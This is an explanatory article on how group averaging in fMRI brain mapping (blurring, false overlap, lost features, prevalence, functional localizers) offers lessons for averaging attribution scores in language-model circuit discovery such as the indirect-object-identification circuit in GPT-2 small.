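# From group-average brain maps to individual brains: lessons for interpreting language models

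## How brain maps and language model circuits are made

Brain mapping is the study of which parts of the brain do what. Its main tool since the early 1990s has been functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain while a person lies in a scanner. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim. Its researchers look inside artificial neural networks, especially language models, for the parts that produce a given behaviour. Researchers in both fields tend to take many noisy measurements, average them, and draw one map from the average. Brain researchers average over people, while language model researchers mostly average over inputs to a single model.

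Brain researchers have had more time than language model researchers to learn the drawbacks of averaging across individuals. In *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*, Gordon, Laumann and colleagues scanned ten people for many hours each and found that the group-average map lacked some features that most of the ten had. Judging whether language model research has a similar problem requires some knowledge of how researchers make each kind of map.

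### What fMRI measures

When neurons become active, more blood flows to that part of the brain, bringing more oxygen than the cells use. The surplus slightly alters the signal the scanner measures. Poldrack, Mumford and Nichols, in *Handbook of Functional MRI Data Analysis*, call this the blood oxygenation level dependent (BOLD) signal. It is an indirect and slow measure of neural activity. Neurons may fire for only milliseconds, but the blood flow takes about 5 seconds to peak, then dips below its starting level and needs at least 15 to 20 seconds to recover.

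The signal is also noisy. Heartbeat, breathing and head movement disturb it, the scanner is not perfectly stable, and the baseline drifts slowly for reasons researchers only partly understand. But the response is close to linear, so the signal after a series of events is roughly the sum of the responses to each event. A researcher who knows when the pictures appeared can therefore predict the signal in a responsive spot and measure how strongly each spot follows that prediction.

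An fMRI image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue usually a few millimetres across. The raw brightness of a voxel means very little, so researchers look at the difference between two conditions, which is a task contrast. In an early study from 1992, Kwong and colleagues alternated blocks of visual stimulation with blocks of no stimulation and subtracted one from the other, and the change in visual cortex was plain even to the eye. For person i and voxel v, a contrast gives one number:

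β_i(v) = signal during the task − signal during the control condition

A brain map depends on the control condition as well as the task. If researchers subtract brain activity while people stare at a blank screen from activity while they read words, the map includes everything from vision to grammar. Using strings of false letters as the control instead removes most of the visual activity.

Some scans involve no task. In *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain*, Biswal, Yetkin and colleagues (1995) took 512 images of the resting brain, one every 250 milliseconds for a little over two minutes. They had already used hand movements to find the motor areas. At rest, the slow fluctuations in those areas (slower than one cycle in ten seconds) were correlated with each other and with those in several other regions involved in movement. The correlation over time between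 two locations is called their functional connectivity. Two locations can correlate strongly without a nerve fibre running directly between them. A brain network is a set of regions, often far apart, that fluctuate together.

### The standard group pipeline

A typical laboratory turns scans into a group-average map in five steps. Software packages differ in the details and sometimes in the order.

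1. Scan each person briefly. Gordon and colleagues put the usual amount at 5 to 20 minutes of data per person. Software then shifts the images to undo small head movements.

2. Align everyone to a template. Brains differ in size and shape, so software shifts, rotates and stretches each one until its anatomy fits a standard brain. The most widely used template is MNI152, according to Dubois and Adolphs (2016), in *Building a science of individual differences from fMRI*. Some methods instead treat the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a folded sheet and match up the folds. Either way, a voxel's coordinates now refer to the same anatomical place in everybody.

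3. Smooth. Software replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it, with weights that follow a bell curve. The usual width is 5 to 8 millimetres, by the account in Discover's *fMRI Analysis in 1000 Words*. At a width of 8, a voxel 4 millimetres from the centre counts half as much as the centre itself. Blurring suppresses random noise, and it also makes one person's results overlap more with another's. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* gives variation in the folds of the cortex as one reason for choosing a width of 10 millimetres.

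4. Average and test. Each person now contributes one effect, β_i(v), at each voxel. The researcher takes the mean over all n people and divides it by its standard error, which reflects how much people differ from each other:

   t(v) = mean of β_i(v) ÷ (standard deviation of β_i(v) ÷ √n)

The teaching example in FMRIB's *FMRI Group Analysis* tests at each voxel whether the mean effect in one group of eight people is greater than zero.

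5. Threshold. Only voxels whose t exceeds a cut-off appear on the map. The cut-off has to be strict because the same test runs at a huge number of voxels, and many would pass an ordinary one by luck. To hold the error rate to 5% over the whole brain, the speech study just mentioned required odds of less than one in a million at any single voxel.

Researchers took some time to settle on step 4. Some early researchers joined everyone's recordings and analysed them as one long scan, so a single person with a strong response could produce a "group" result. By estimating one effect per person and then testing across people, researchers could draw conclusions about the population the volunteers came from.

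The resting-state version works much the same way, but it replaces β_i(v) with a table of correlations between every pair of locations in person i's brain. Researchers average these tables across people, then group locations with similar connections into networks.

### Why researchers averaged, and what they got for it

Researchers averaged brain scans across people mainly to reduce noise. A few minutes of data from one person give a poor map of that person's brain. If the noise in different people's scans is independent, averaging scans from n people divides the noise by √n, so averaging sixteen people's scans cuts it to a quarter.

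Averaging brain images across people is older than fMRI. Fox, Mintun and colleagues (1988), in *Enhanced detection of focal brain responses using intersubject averaging and change-distribution analysis*, tried it with positron emission tomography (PET), an earlier method that follows a radioactive tracer in the blood. They vibrated volunteers' hands, subtracted a scan taken at rest, and checked for the expected response in the brain's touch area. They detected it half the time in single images and every time when they averaged three or more, with no false alarms at any level of averaging. Scanners were expensive and sessions were short, so it makes sense that the field adopted averaging.

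Gordon and colleagues, who went on to argue for studying individuals, credit group averaging with revealing many of the basic principles of how the brain is organised. In *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, Petersen, Fox and colleagues averaged PET images across people to separate the brain areas involved in processing single words. Seeing or hearing a word activated areas specific to vision or hearing, saying one aloud activated motor and premotor areas, and tasks that depended on meaning or attention activated others. *Towards personalized precision functional mapping in infancy* recounts how resting-state studies later produced a fairly stable list of networks in the adult brain, between 7 and 14 depending on the study. Those networks closely resemble the patterns that tasks evoke, which is decent evidence that they are more than a by-product of the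 statistics.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, which have only a few kinds of parts.

At each token position, the model carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word can put most of its weight on an earlier word and copy information about that word forward. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits.

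Every part of the model reads from the same stream, so it can use what any earlier part wrote there. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and each route from an earlier node to a later one as an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is among those interpretability researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. A circuit is a small subgraph that is supposed to produce one behaviour. Researchers can also draw finer graphs whose nodes are single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features.

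The standard example of a behaviour comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small prompts like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The sensible next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, with varying names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

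### Activation patching

To find out which parts of the model are responsible, researchers change the outputs of its internal components. They need a second, corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely to come next. Activation patching then takes three runs, roughly as described in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores each component's output, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then repeats the corrupted run with one component's output replaced by its stored clean value. If the logit difference rises back towards its clean level, that component carries information that matters for the task.

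Researchers can also patch a corrupted value into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and uses denoising for patching a clean value into a corrupted run. Researchers use denoising to find which clean values are enough to restore the behaviour, and noising to find which corrupted values break it.

The corrupted prompt serves the same purpose as the control condition in a brain scan, and the choice matters just as much. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that this choice largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, the experiment tests how the model picks the indirect object over a random name, rather than how it comes up with the indirect object in the first place.

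Wang and colleagues used a more selective version, path patching, which alters only what one head passes directly to chosen later parts. Their corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. They patched each head on many random prompts and averaged the change in logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the output. Three of them pushed the model towards "Mary", and two pushed it the other way. The researchers worked backwards from these heads to a circuit of 26 heads and an account of what they do. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and the last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

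### From scores to a circuit

Tracing a circuit by hand like this is slow, so researchers have automated much of it. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common workflow, also in five steps.

1. Write a dataset for the task. Hanna and colleagues generated 1,000 sentences for IOI, each with a corrupted partner.

2. Score every edge on every input. The attribution score s(e; x_i) estimates how much edge e contributes to the output on input x_i.

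3. Average the scores over the dataset:

   S(e) = (1/n) × [s(e; x_1) + s(e; x_2) + … + s(e; x_n)]

4. Keep the top edges. Researchers rank the edges by S(e) and generally take the smallest set that reaches a target level of faithfulness, often 80% or more.

5. Test faithfulness on held-out inputs, to see whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on prompts that played no part in finding it.

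The most direct way to do step 2 is to patch each edge in turn, but for GPT-2 small that means more than 32,000 extra runs per input. Edge attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, it takes the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs, and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with v's input:

s(e; x) ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss at v's input)

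Here the loss is the task measure with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge would hurt performance. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus a forward and a backward pass on the clean one, are enough to score all the edges at once. The estimate can be wrong where the gradient is flat, since a larger change might still have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over five points between the corrupted input and the clean one. ACDC, an older algorithm, starts with the full graph and removes edges that make little difference, instead of ranking them by score (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*).

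For the faithfulness test, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts but feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. Write m(C) for the logit difference that survives, m(G) for that of the full model, and m(∅) for that of the model with everything corrupted. Faithfulness is then

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(G) − m(∅)]

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit. The value can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, and it can fall below 0. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison without the m(∅) terms. Their 26 heads kept about 3.10 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, or 87%.

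Faithfulness depends on how many edges a circuit keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and plot a curve. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and the line at 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model in either direction, so a smaller value is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a contest in finding circuits, uses both measures.

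The circuit workflow has no alignment step, and with a single model it mostly does not need one. Every prompt runs through the same network, so the edge between two heads is the same edge on every prompt. Researchers do need something like alignment when they keep track of word positions. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside their circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over other sentences. They averaged only over sentences built on the same template, because otherwise the fifth word might be a name in one sentence and a verb in another.

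Brain researchers average over people before applying the threshold that decides what goes on the map, and circuit researchers average over prompts before keeping the top edges. Either group could instead draw a separate map for each person or prompt and then count how often each voxel or edge appears. The two approaches give much the same result if all the people, or all the prompts, share the same underlying pattern and differ only by modest noise.

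## What averaging does to maps that differ

Functional brain maps differ from person to person. In *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked in 677 people for 116 regions taken from a group atlas. They found 92 of the regions in everyone, but their size, shape and position varied. Part of this variation is measurement error. When they mapped the same person from two scanning sessions, the two versions of a region had an average Dice coefficient of about 0.70, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. But there are also real differences between people, and template alignment cannot remove all of them because it matches anatomy. As Leipold and Moffat (2025) point out in *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity*, the same functional area may sit at different anatomical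 places in different people, especially in frontal and parietal cortex.

Averaging such maps can go wrong in three ways:

- Blurring turns a change that is sharp in every individual map into a gradual one in the average.
- False overlap puts two functions at the same place on the group-average map, although no individual has tissue that serves both.
- Loss of small features removes something that every individual has, because its average strength stays below the threshold at every location.

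All three follow from the same arithmetic. Imagine the cortex as a line, with a response f(x) at position x, in millimetres. Everyone has the same pattern, but person i's copy is shifted by a distance d_i, so that person's map is f(x − d_i). Over a very large group, the average map is

g(x) = average of f(x − d) over all the shifts d in the population

Averaging blurs a map in the same way as the smoothing step in the standard pipeline, except that the amount of blur depends on how much people differ. In the examples below, the shifts follow a bell curve, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

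### A boundary and a patch

Suppose that tissue to the left of a boundary responds only to task A, with strength 1, and tissue to the right responds only to task B. The boundary sits at x = 0 on average and varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 mm. At any position x, the people who respond to task A are those whose boundary lies further to the right. The average responses are therefore

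A(x) = 1 − Φ(x/5) and B(x) = Φ(x/5)

The average responses to tasks A and B both equal 0.5 at the mean boundary, so the group appears to respond to both tasks at half strength. In each person, the response to task A drops from 1 to 0 at a single point, but the group average falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 12.8 mm.

The width of the false overlap depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, both averages exceed it wherever x is within 0.84 standard deviations (4.2 mm) of the mean boundary, which makes a band about 8.4 mm wide. Nobody in the group has any tissue that responds to both tasks, but someone looking at the group-average map could reasonably conclude that this band does something the two tasks have in common.

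Now take a patch 6 mm wide that everyone has, again with strength 1, whose centre varies with a standard deviation of 6 mm. The average at x is the share of people whose patch covers x:

g(x) = Φ((x + 3)/6) − Φ((x − 3)/6)

The average peaks at x = 0, where it equals about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the patch vanishes, though every person has it. Without a threshold, it appears as a weak hump about 15 mm wide at half its height, which looks more like a large, faint region than a small, strong one. A threshold of 0.5 removes any patch narrower than about 1.35 times the standard deviation of its position, or about 8 mm when the standard deviation is 6 mm.

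One reason to use a threshold of 0.5 is that maps of brain networks often give each location a single label, and a majority vote between two labels applies that threshold. If the patch belongs to one network and its surroundings to another, then even at the location where the most people have the patch, only 38% have its network and 62% have the other one. A majority vote labels the whole area as surroundings, so the patch is missing from the map, much as real features were missing from Gordon and colleagues' group-average map.

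Smoothing blurs the group average further. A filter 8 mm wide has a standard deviation of 3.4 mm, which combines with the variation between people. The band of false overlap grows from 8.4 to about 10.2 mm, and the patch's peak falls from 0.38 to about 0.34.

### Why scanning more people does not help

Averaging over more people reduces the sampling error but not the blur. At the centre of the patch, the true value is 1 in 38% of people and 0 in the rest, so the standard error of an average over N people is about 0.49/√N. As N grows, the average gets closer to 0.38, even though the value is 1 in any person whose patch covers that spot.

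We can also use the group average at that spot to predict the value in a new person. The expected squared error is about 0.246 with 25 people in the group and about 0.236 with 2,500. Scanning a hundred times as many people reduces the error by only 4%, because nearly all the error comes from real differences between people.

Larger groups can even make false overlap worse, because researchers usually threshold t rather than the average itself. If a share p of people respond at a location with strength 1 and the rest do not respond at all, then

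t = √(N × p/(1 − p))

Since t grows with N, the minority needed to pass the same cut-off gets smaller as N increases. The table gives the results for the two examples, with a cut-off of t = 5 and no measurement noise.

| People in the group | Standard error of the patch's peak (0.38) | Width of the band significant for both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0 mm |
| 100 | 0.05 | 8.4 mm |
| 400 | 0.02 | 15.6 mm |
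| 1,000 | 0.015 | 19.7 mm |

Measurement noise would make the bands narrower, but they would still widen as the group grew. The average response is above zero throughout the band, so the test is working correctly. The mistake is concluding from an above-zero average that the tissue responds to both tasks.

### The average, most people and everyone

A group t test assesses only whether the mean effect differs from zero, not whether most people, or every person, shows the effect. In the table's second row, a location where 20 people in 100 respond reaches t = 5. The average there, 0.2, would be the same if all 100 people responded with strength 0.2. Attribution scores averaged over prompts have the same ambiguity.

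Displacement is one reason only some people might respond at a given spot. Another, according to Leipold and Moffat, is that people may do the same task with different strategies that draw on different regions. Averaging their maps can then produce a map that fits none of them, even with perfect alignment.

Many readers take a claim about the mean to be a claim about most people, which McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023, *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*) call the group-to-person generalizability problem. Most of the researchers and laypeople they surveyed thought claims based on group effects were meant to represent most participants. But they found published claims in experimental psychology that described only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one. *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*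 (Speelman and McGann, 2020) proposes that researchers look at the range of individual behaviour and work out how pervasive an effect is.

Prevalence inference does this with a formal test. The researcher tests each person separately, counts the positive results, and asks what share γ of the population must have the effect to make that count plausible. A positive result can be true or false, so

P(positive) = γ × sensitivity + (1 − γ) × false positive rate

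If a researcher tests 20 people with a false positive rate of 5% and nobody has the effect, four or more will test positive less than 2% of the time. Four positives are therefore enough to show that somebody has the effect. Showing that most people have it takes 15 positives at the usual 5% significance level. If exactly half the population had the effect and the test had perfect sensitivity, meaning it detected the effect in everyone who had it, each person would have a 52.5% chance of testing positive. Fifteen or more positives would then occur about 3.5% of the time, and fourteen or more about 9%.

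No finite sample can establish that everyone has an effect. If all 20 people in a study test positive, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 85% of the population has the effect. Someone who has the effect may also test negative because the scan was too short. If 15 of the 20 test positive, the best estimate of prevalence is 74% if the test detects every true case, but 93% if it detects only 80% of them. Estimating prevalence therefore requires decent data from each person.

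Estimating prevalence also requires deciding what counts as the same effect in two people. The patch in the example has a prevalence of at most 38% if it must be at a fixed location, but 100% if it can be anywhere in the neighbourhood.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Another problem arises when researchers use differences between people to draw conclusions about how one person varies over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster tend to make fewer typos, because they are more experienced. But when any one person types faster than usual, they make more typos. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

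Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, gives a formula for the correlation a researcher finds by measuring many people once:

ρ = η_BX η_BY ρ_B + η_WX η_WY ρ_W

Here ρ_B is the correlation between people's long-run averages, and ρ_W is the correlation within people over time. The weights depend on η²_BX, the share of the variance in X that reflects stable differences between people, on η²_WX, the remainder, and on the same two shares for Y. Suppose that stable differences account for 80% of the variance in both speed and typos, that ρ_B is −0.6, and that ρ_W is +0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.38. The researcher could not tell from this number alone that the relationship within each typist is positive.

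Statistics from a group describe the processes within a person if those processes are ergodic, a term from physics. The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this argument for psychology in 2004. Ergodicity requires homogeneity, which means that every person follows the same statistical model, and stationarity, which means that the model's properties, such as its mean and variance, do not change over time. If both hold, following one person for long enough gives the same statistics as measuring many people at one moment. Learning breaks stationarity, and almost any lasting difference between people breaks homogeneity.

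Fisher and colleagues measured how far real data depart from this. They took six existing datasets in which people had repeatedly reported their moods or had their heart rate recorded. For each person they computed correlations over time, and for each occasion they computed the same correlations across people. In a sample of 78 people, depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people but only 0.47 on average within a person. That sample mixed patients with healthy volunteers, which probably inflated the correlation across people. In three other samples, the two average correlations between positive and negative mood differed by only 0.04 to 0.08. Overall, the across-person and within-person averages agreed in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in five.

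The spread differed much more. Correlations varied between individuals 2 to 4 times as much as they varied between occasions. For single variables such as worry, Fisher and colleagues reported ratios from 3.8 to 13.2, but those larger ratios are misleading. In the sample of 78, the reported spread of depressed mood was 22.0 for individuals and 2.8 for the group. Dividing 22.0 by √78 gives 2.5, so the group figure is about what one would expect for the standard error of a mean, and it shows little about how people differ. Hamaker and Oisín Ryan made this objection in a published letter. The response from Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*, is subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates", which fairly describes what the group figure measures.

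The result for correlations is more convincing. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would make a correlation near 0.47 vary between people with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07. The observed standard deviation was 0.23, so people really differed in how closely their low mood and loss of pleasure moved together.

In another letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried dispute the claim that group findings generalise only under ergodicity. They argue that researchers can often account for the ways in which people differ and then generalise. Randomised trials do something similar by design, though they estimate the effect for the average person and still assume stability over time. The argument seems right, and it matters for brain maps. A task contrast is a difference within each person, so stable differences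 between people cannot reverse its sign as they can in the typing example. Averaging still blurs contrasts and can hide a silent majority. The reversal can also occur in correlations across people between brain activity and behaviour.

### A reversal in more than 4,000 children

*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in brain data from 4,423 children aged 9 or 10. Each child did 360 trials in the scanner, pressing a button to indicate the direction of an arrow. In 60 of the trials, a stop signal appeared and the child had to hold back. The researchers first compared children with each other, using each child's average brain activation and average reaction time, and then compared trials within each child.

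Children who were slower on average had more activation in the default mode network, a set of regions that is typically more active at rest than during demanding tasks. But on trials when a given child was slower than usual, that network was less active. The researchers also used a computational model to estimate the time needed to stop on each stop trial. Children who stopped faster had more activation in many regions, including frontal and parietal ones, but within a child, such regions were more active on trials when stopping was slower.

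The two analyses used slightly different brain measures, which is one reason for caution. The comparison between children used the difference in activation between successful stop trials and correct go trials, while the comparison within children tracked the signal from trial to trial. But Mistry and colleagues tried four versions of the comparison between children for each of four behavioural measures, and the results between and within children diverged in all 16 cases. One odd choice of contrast is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

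But the within-child findings are averages over children, and many are small. The maps include effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.1, where d is the mean association divided by its standard deviation across children. With 4,423 children, a d of 0.1 gives a t of about 6.7. If the associations follow a bell curve, though, only 54% of children have an estimated association in the same direction as the mean. At a d of 0.3, 62% do. Noise in each child's estimate pulls these percentages towards 50%, so the true ones may be higher.

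Some of the disagreement is systematic. Mistry and colleagues split the children by how their expectations changed as go trials accumulated. Of these children, 1,936 sensibly came to expect a stop signal more, and the other 2,487 came to expect it less. In half of the networks, the association between brain activity and stopping time had opposite signs in the two groups. In the anterior salience network, which helps detect important events, the association was about 0.3 in the children who expected the signal less and not significant in the others. It was about 0.15 in the full sample, which describes neither group. In an earlier version of the paper, Mistry and colleagues measured nonergodicity as the share of children whose own association had the opposite sign to the one between children. This prevalence is arguably more informative than the reversal of the average.

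### When the average does not belong to the group

Averaging can fail even when there is no measurement noise and no doubt about which part corresponds to which. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) studied a simulated neuron with five kinds of channel that pass electric current across its membrane. Each kind has a maximal conductance, which sets how much current it can carry. They varied these conductances at random and selected the neurons that fired exactly one spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. When they averaged each conductance over those neurons and built a new neuron from the five averages, it fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

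The average fails because the successful combinations form a strongly curved region in the space of possible conductances, and their mean lies outside it, much as a banana's centre of mass can lie outside the banana. Golowasch and colleagues conclude that averages can fail wherever behaviour depends on interactions among highly variable components. Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires one spike only when the product of its two conductances is 4. A neuron with conductances of 1 and 4 fires one spike, as does one with 4 and 1. A neuron with their average conductances, 2.5 and 2.5, does not, because the product is 6.25.

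## Matching regions across people by location or by function

To average brain maps, or to count how many people share a feature, researchers must first decide which part of one brain corresponds to which part of another. The standard pipeline matches parts by their template coordinates. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare this to looking for the Gulf Stream at a fixed latitude and longitude. The point where the current leaves the American coast can shift by up to a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers locate the current by its temperature before measuring it. Brain researchers can likewise match regions by anatomy, connectivity or function instead of coordinates.

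### Coordinates, anatomy and connectivity

Matching regions by coordinates requires only an anatomical scan, but it is imprecise even for areas with a consistent anatomical location. The primary visual cortex lies along the same fold, the calcarine sulcus, in everyone. But when researchers located it under the microscope in ten postmortem brains, its template coordinates differed somewhat from brain to brain.

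Anatomical matching works well for structures such as the amygdala and hippocampus, which a researcher can outline on each person's scan, but most areas of the cortex have no visible border. Aligning brains by their cortical folds matches the early visual areas better than aligning them by coordinates, but Saxe and colleagues report that it does little better for regions that respond most to a category such as faces. The folds are also an unreliable guide to the boundaries between types of tissue.

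Matching by connectivity means finding the region in each brain that has similar correlations with the rest of the brain. Li and colleagues used resting scans to match 116 regions across people, then checked the result on tasks not used in the matching. Two people's task responses were more alike in individually matched regions than in regions from a group atlas. Correlations between the individually matched regions also predicted scores on a test of fluid intelligence better (r = 0.30, about 9% of the variance) than correlations between the atlas regions did (r = 0.21, about 4%).

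Connectivity is only a partial guide to function. Across pairs of people, differences in the layout of their regions had a correlation of 0.28 with differences in their task responses. Noise in both measures lowers that figure, but the two kinds of matching probably wouldn't be interchangeable even without it.

### The functional localizer

Matching by function means choosing tissue by what it does. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues looked for a part of the visual system specialised for faces. They showed people faces and common objects, and in 12 of 15 people they found a patch in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to objects. They then measured how each person's patch responded to new pictures, such as houses and hands. The patch became known as the fusiform face area (FFA), and the short test that finds it is called a functional localizer.

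The method has four steps:

1. Run the localizer contrast in person i, for example faces minus objects.

2. Within a broad search area, select the set S_i of voxels that respond to the contrast.

3. In data that played no part in step 2, average the response to each condition c over those voxels:

   R_i(c) = mean of β_i(v, c) over all voxels v in S_i

4. Compare the values of R_i(c) between conditions, with one value per person and condition, using an ordinary t test.

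Researchers find the region in each person before averaging the responses, so it can lie at different coordinates in different people. Russell Epstein and Kanwisher used this approach in 1998 to study an area that responds to scenes. They first found the area by comparing its responses to scenes with its responses to faces and objects. In a second experiment, it responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, so the room's layout seemed to matter more than the number of things in it.

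For the FFA, researchers could do step 2 by eye because few other face-selective patches lie nearby. *An algorithmic method for functionally defining regions of interest* (2012) points out that the choice is still somewhat subjective. Step 2 is harder for language because the responses spread over much of the left hemisphere and it is unclear where one region ends and the next begins. *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) presents a procedure for such cases.

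Their localizer contrasts sentences with strings of pronounceable nonwords, such as "CRON DACTOR DID MAMP FAMBED BLALK THE MALVITE". The nonwords match the real words in length and are built from similar syllables, so subtracting the response to nonwords removes most of the response to seeing letters and sounding them out. Most of what remains comes from understanding words and combining them into sentences. The response to sentences could also be larger because people pay more attention to them, so the researchers added a memory test in a second experiment. The test is harder for nonwords, so any effect of effort should raise the response to nonwords instead. The responses looked similar to those in the first experiment.

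To build the search areas, Fedorenko and colleagues overlaid the thresholded maps of 25 people and counted how many people responded at each voxel. An algorithm divided the resulting map into 180 areas, each surrounding a local peak in the count. They kept the 16 areas in which at least 20 people had some response. Each person's region is the set of that person's own responsive voxels inside the area.

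The rule for keeping an area was lenient because a single responsive voxel counted as a response, and some areas contained thousands of voxels. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the average person's region filled only about 15% of the search area. Later tests on a held-out run and on 12 new people, who both read and listened to the material, provide better evidence. Thirteen regions passed, although three narrowly missed significance on one of the four criteria.

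These results also show that coordinates match language regions poorly across people. No voxel was active in more than 18 of the 25 people, and only two voxels reached that number. Within the 13 areas, the fine pattern of responses in one half of a person's data correlated at 0.52 with the pattern in the other half, but at only 0.10 with the pattern in another person's data. Because of noise, even two people with identical patterns would correlate at only roughly 0.52. Correcting for this noise gives a correlation between people of about 0.19 (0.10 ÷ 0.52).

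The original localizer needed 15 to 20 minutes of scanning, but *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) describes one that needs only 3.5 minutes.

### Why the same data cannot both select and test

Step 3 needs separate data because selection favours voxels in which noise happened to increase the measured effect. Suppose an area has 1,000 voxels, none of which responds to the task, and the noise in each voxel's measured effect has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who keeps the top 10% and averages them in the same data will find an effect of about 1.75. In new data, the same voxels will average about zero. If every voxel had a true effect of 0.5, the estimate from the same data would be about 2.25, more than four times the true effect.

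Researchers call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Saxe and colleagues call a common form of it "voxel-sniffing". A researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches the neighbourhood for the voxel with the largest difference, and then graphs that voxel's responses as evidence for the prediction.

Researchers can avoid circularity without running a separate experiment. Fedorenko and colleagues selected voxels using every run except the first, then measured responses in the first. Researchers can also rotate the runs so that each is used once as the test. Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012), in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, note that this also works on old datasets if each person did more than one run.

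### How much individual regions gain

Setting data aside for the localizer leaves less for the main analysis, and a short localizer may be inaccurate. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, ran two consecutive localizer scans on each of 45 people. With a lenient threshold, the voxels that responded to words in the two runs overlapped with a Dice coefficient of 0.64. With the strictest threshold, the coefficient fell to about 0.21, and 8 people had no word region.

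Much of that fall would be expected from a strict cut-off alone. Suppose a set of voxels each have a Z score of 5 on average, with the usual noise. With a cut-off of 5, each voxel passes in only half of all runs, so two runs would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5 for these voxels even if nothing in the brain had changed. With a cut-off of 1.64, nearly all of them would pass both times. One remedy is to select a fixed share of voxels. For example, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses the top 10% in each of five language areas.

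The location of the strongest response also moved between runs, by an average of 7.4 mm for words and 8.3 mm for objects. Individual peaks were on average 15 mm from the group's peak for words and 9 mm for objects. The localizer was therefore a much better guide than the group's peak to where a person's response to words peaked, but only slightly better for objects.

Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko found that individual regions usually beat group methods at detecting effects and at separating neighbouring functions, even when both used the same total amount of data. The 6 mm patch from the earlier example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the noise in a person's average response over a region has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the researcher uses all the data. Using half the data for a localizer raises that to 0.71.

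| Region, 6 mm wide | Average response | People needed for t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates for everyone | 0.37 | 68 |
| Individual, located perfectly | 1.00 | 13 |
| Individual, 65% in the right place | 0.65 | 30 |

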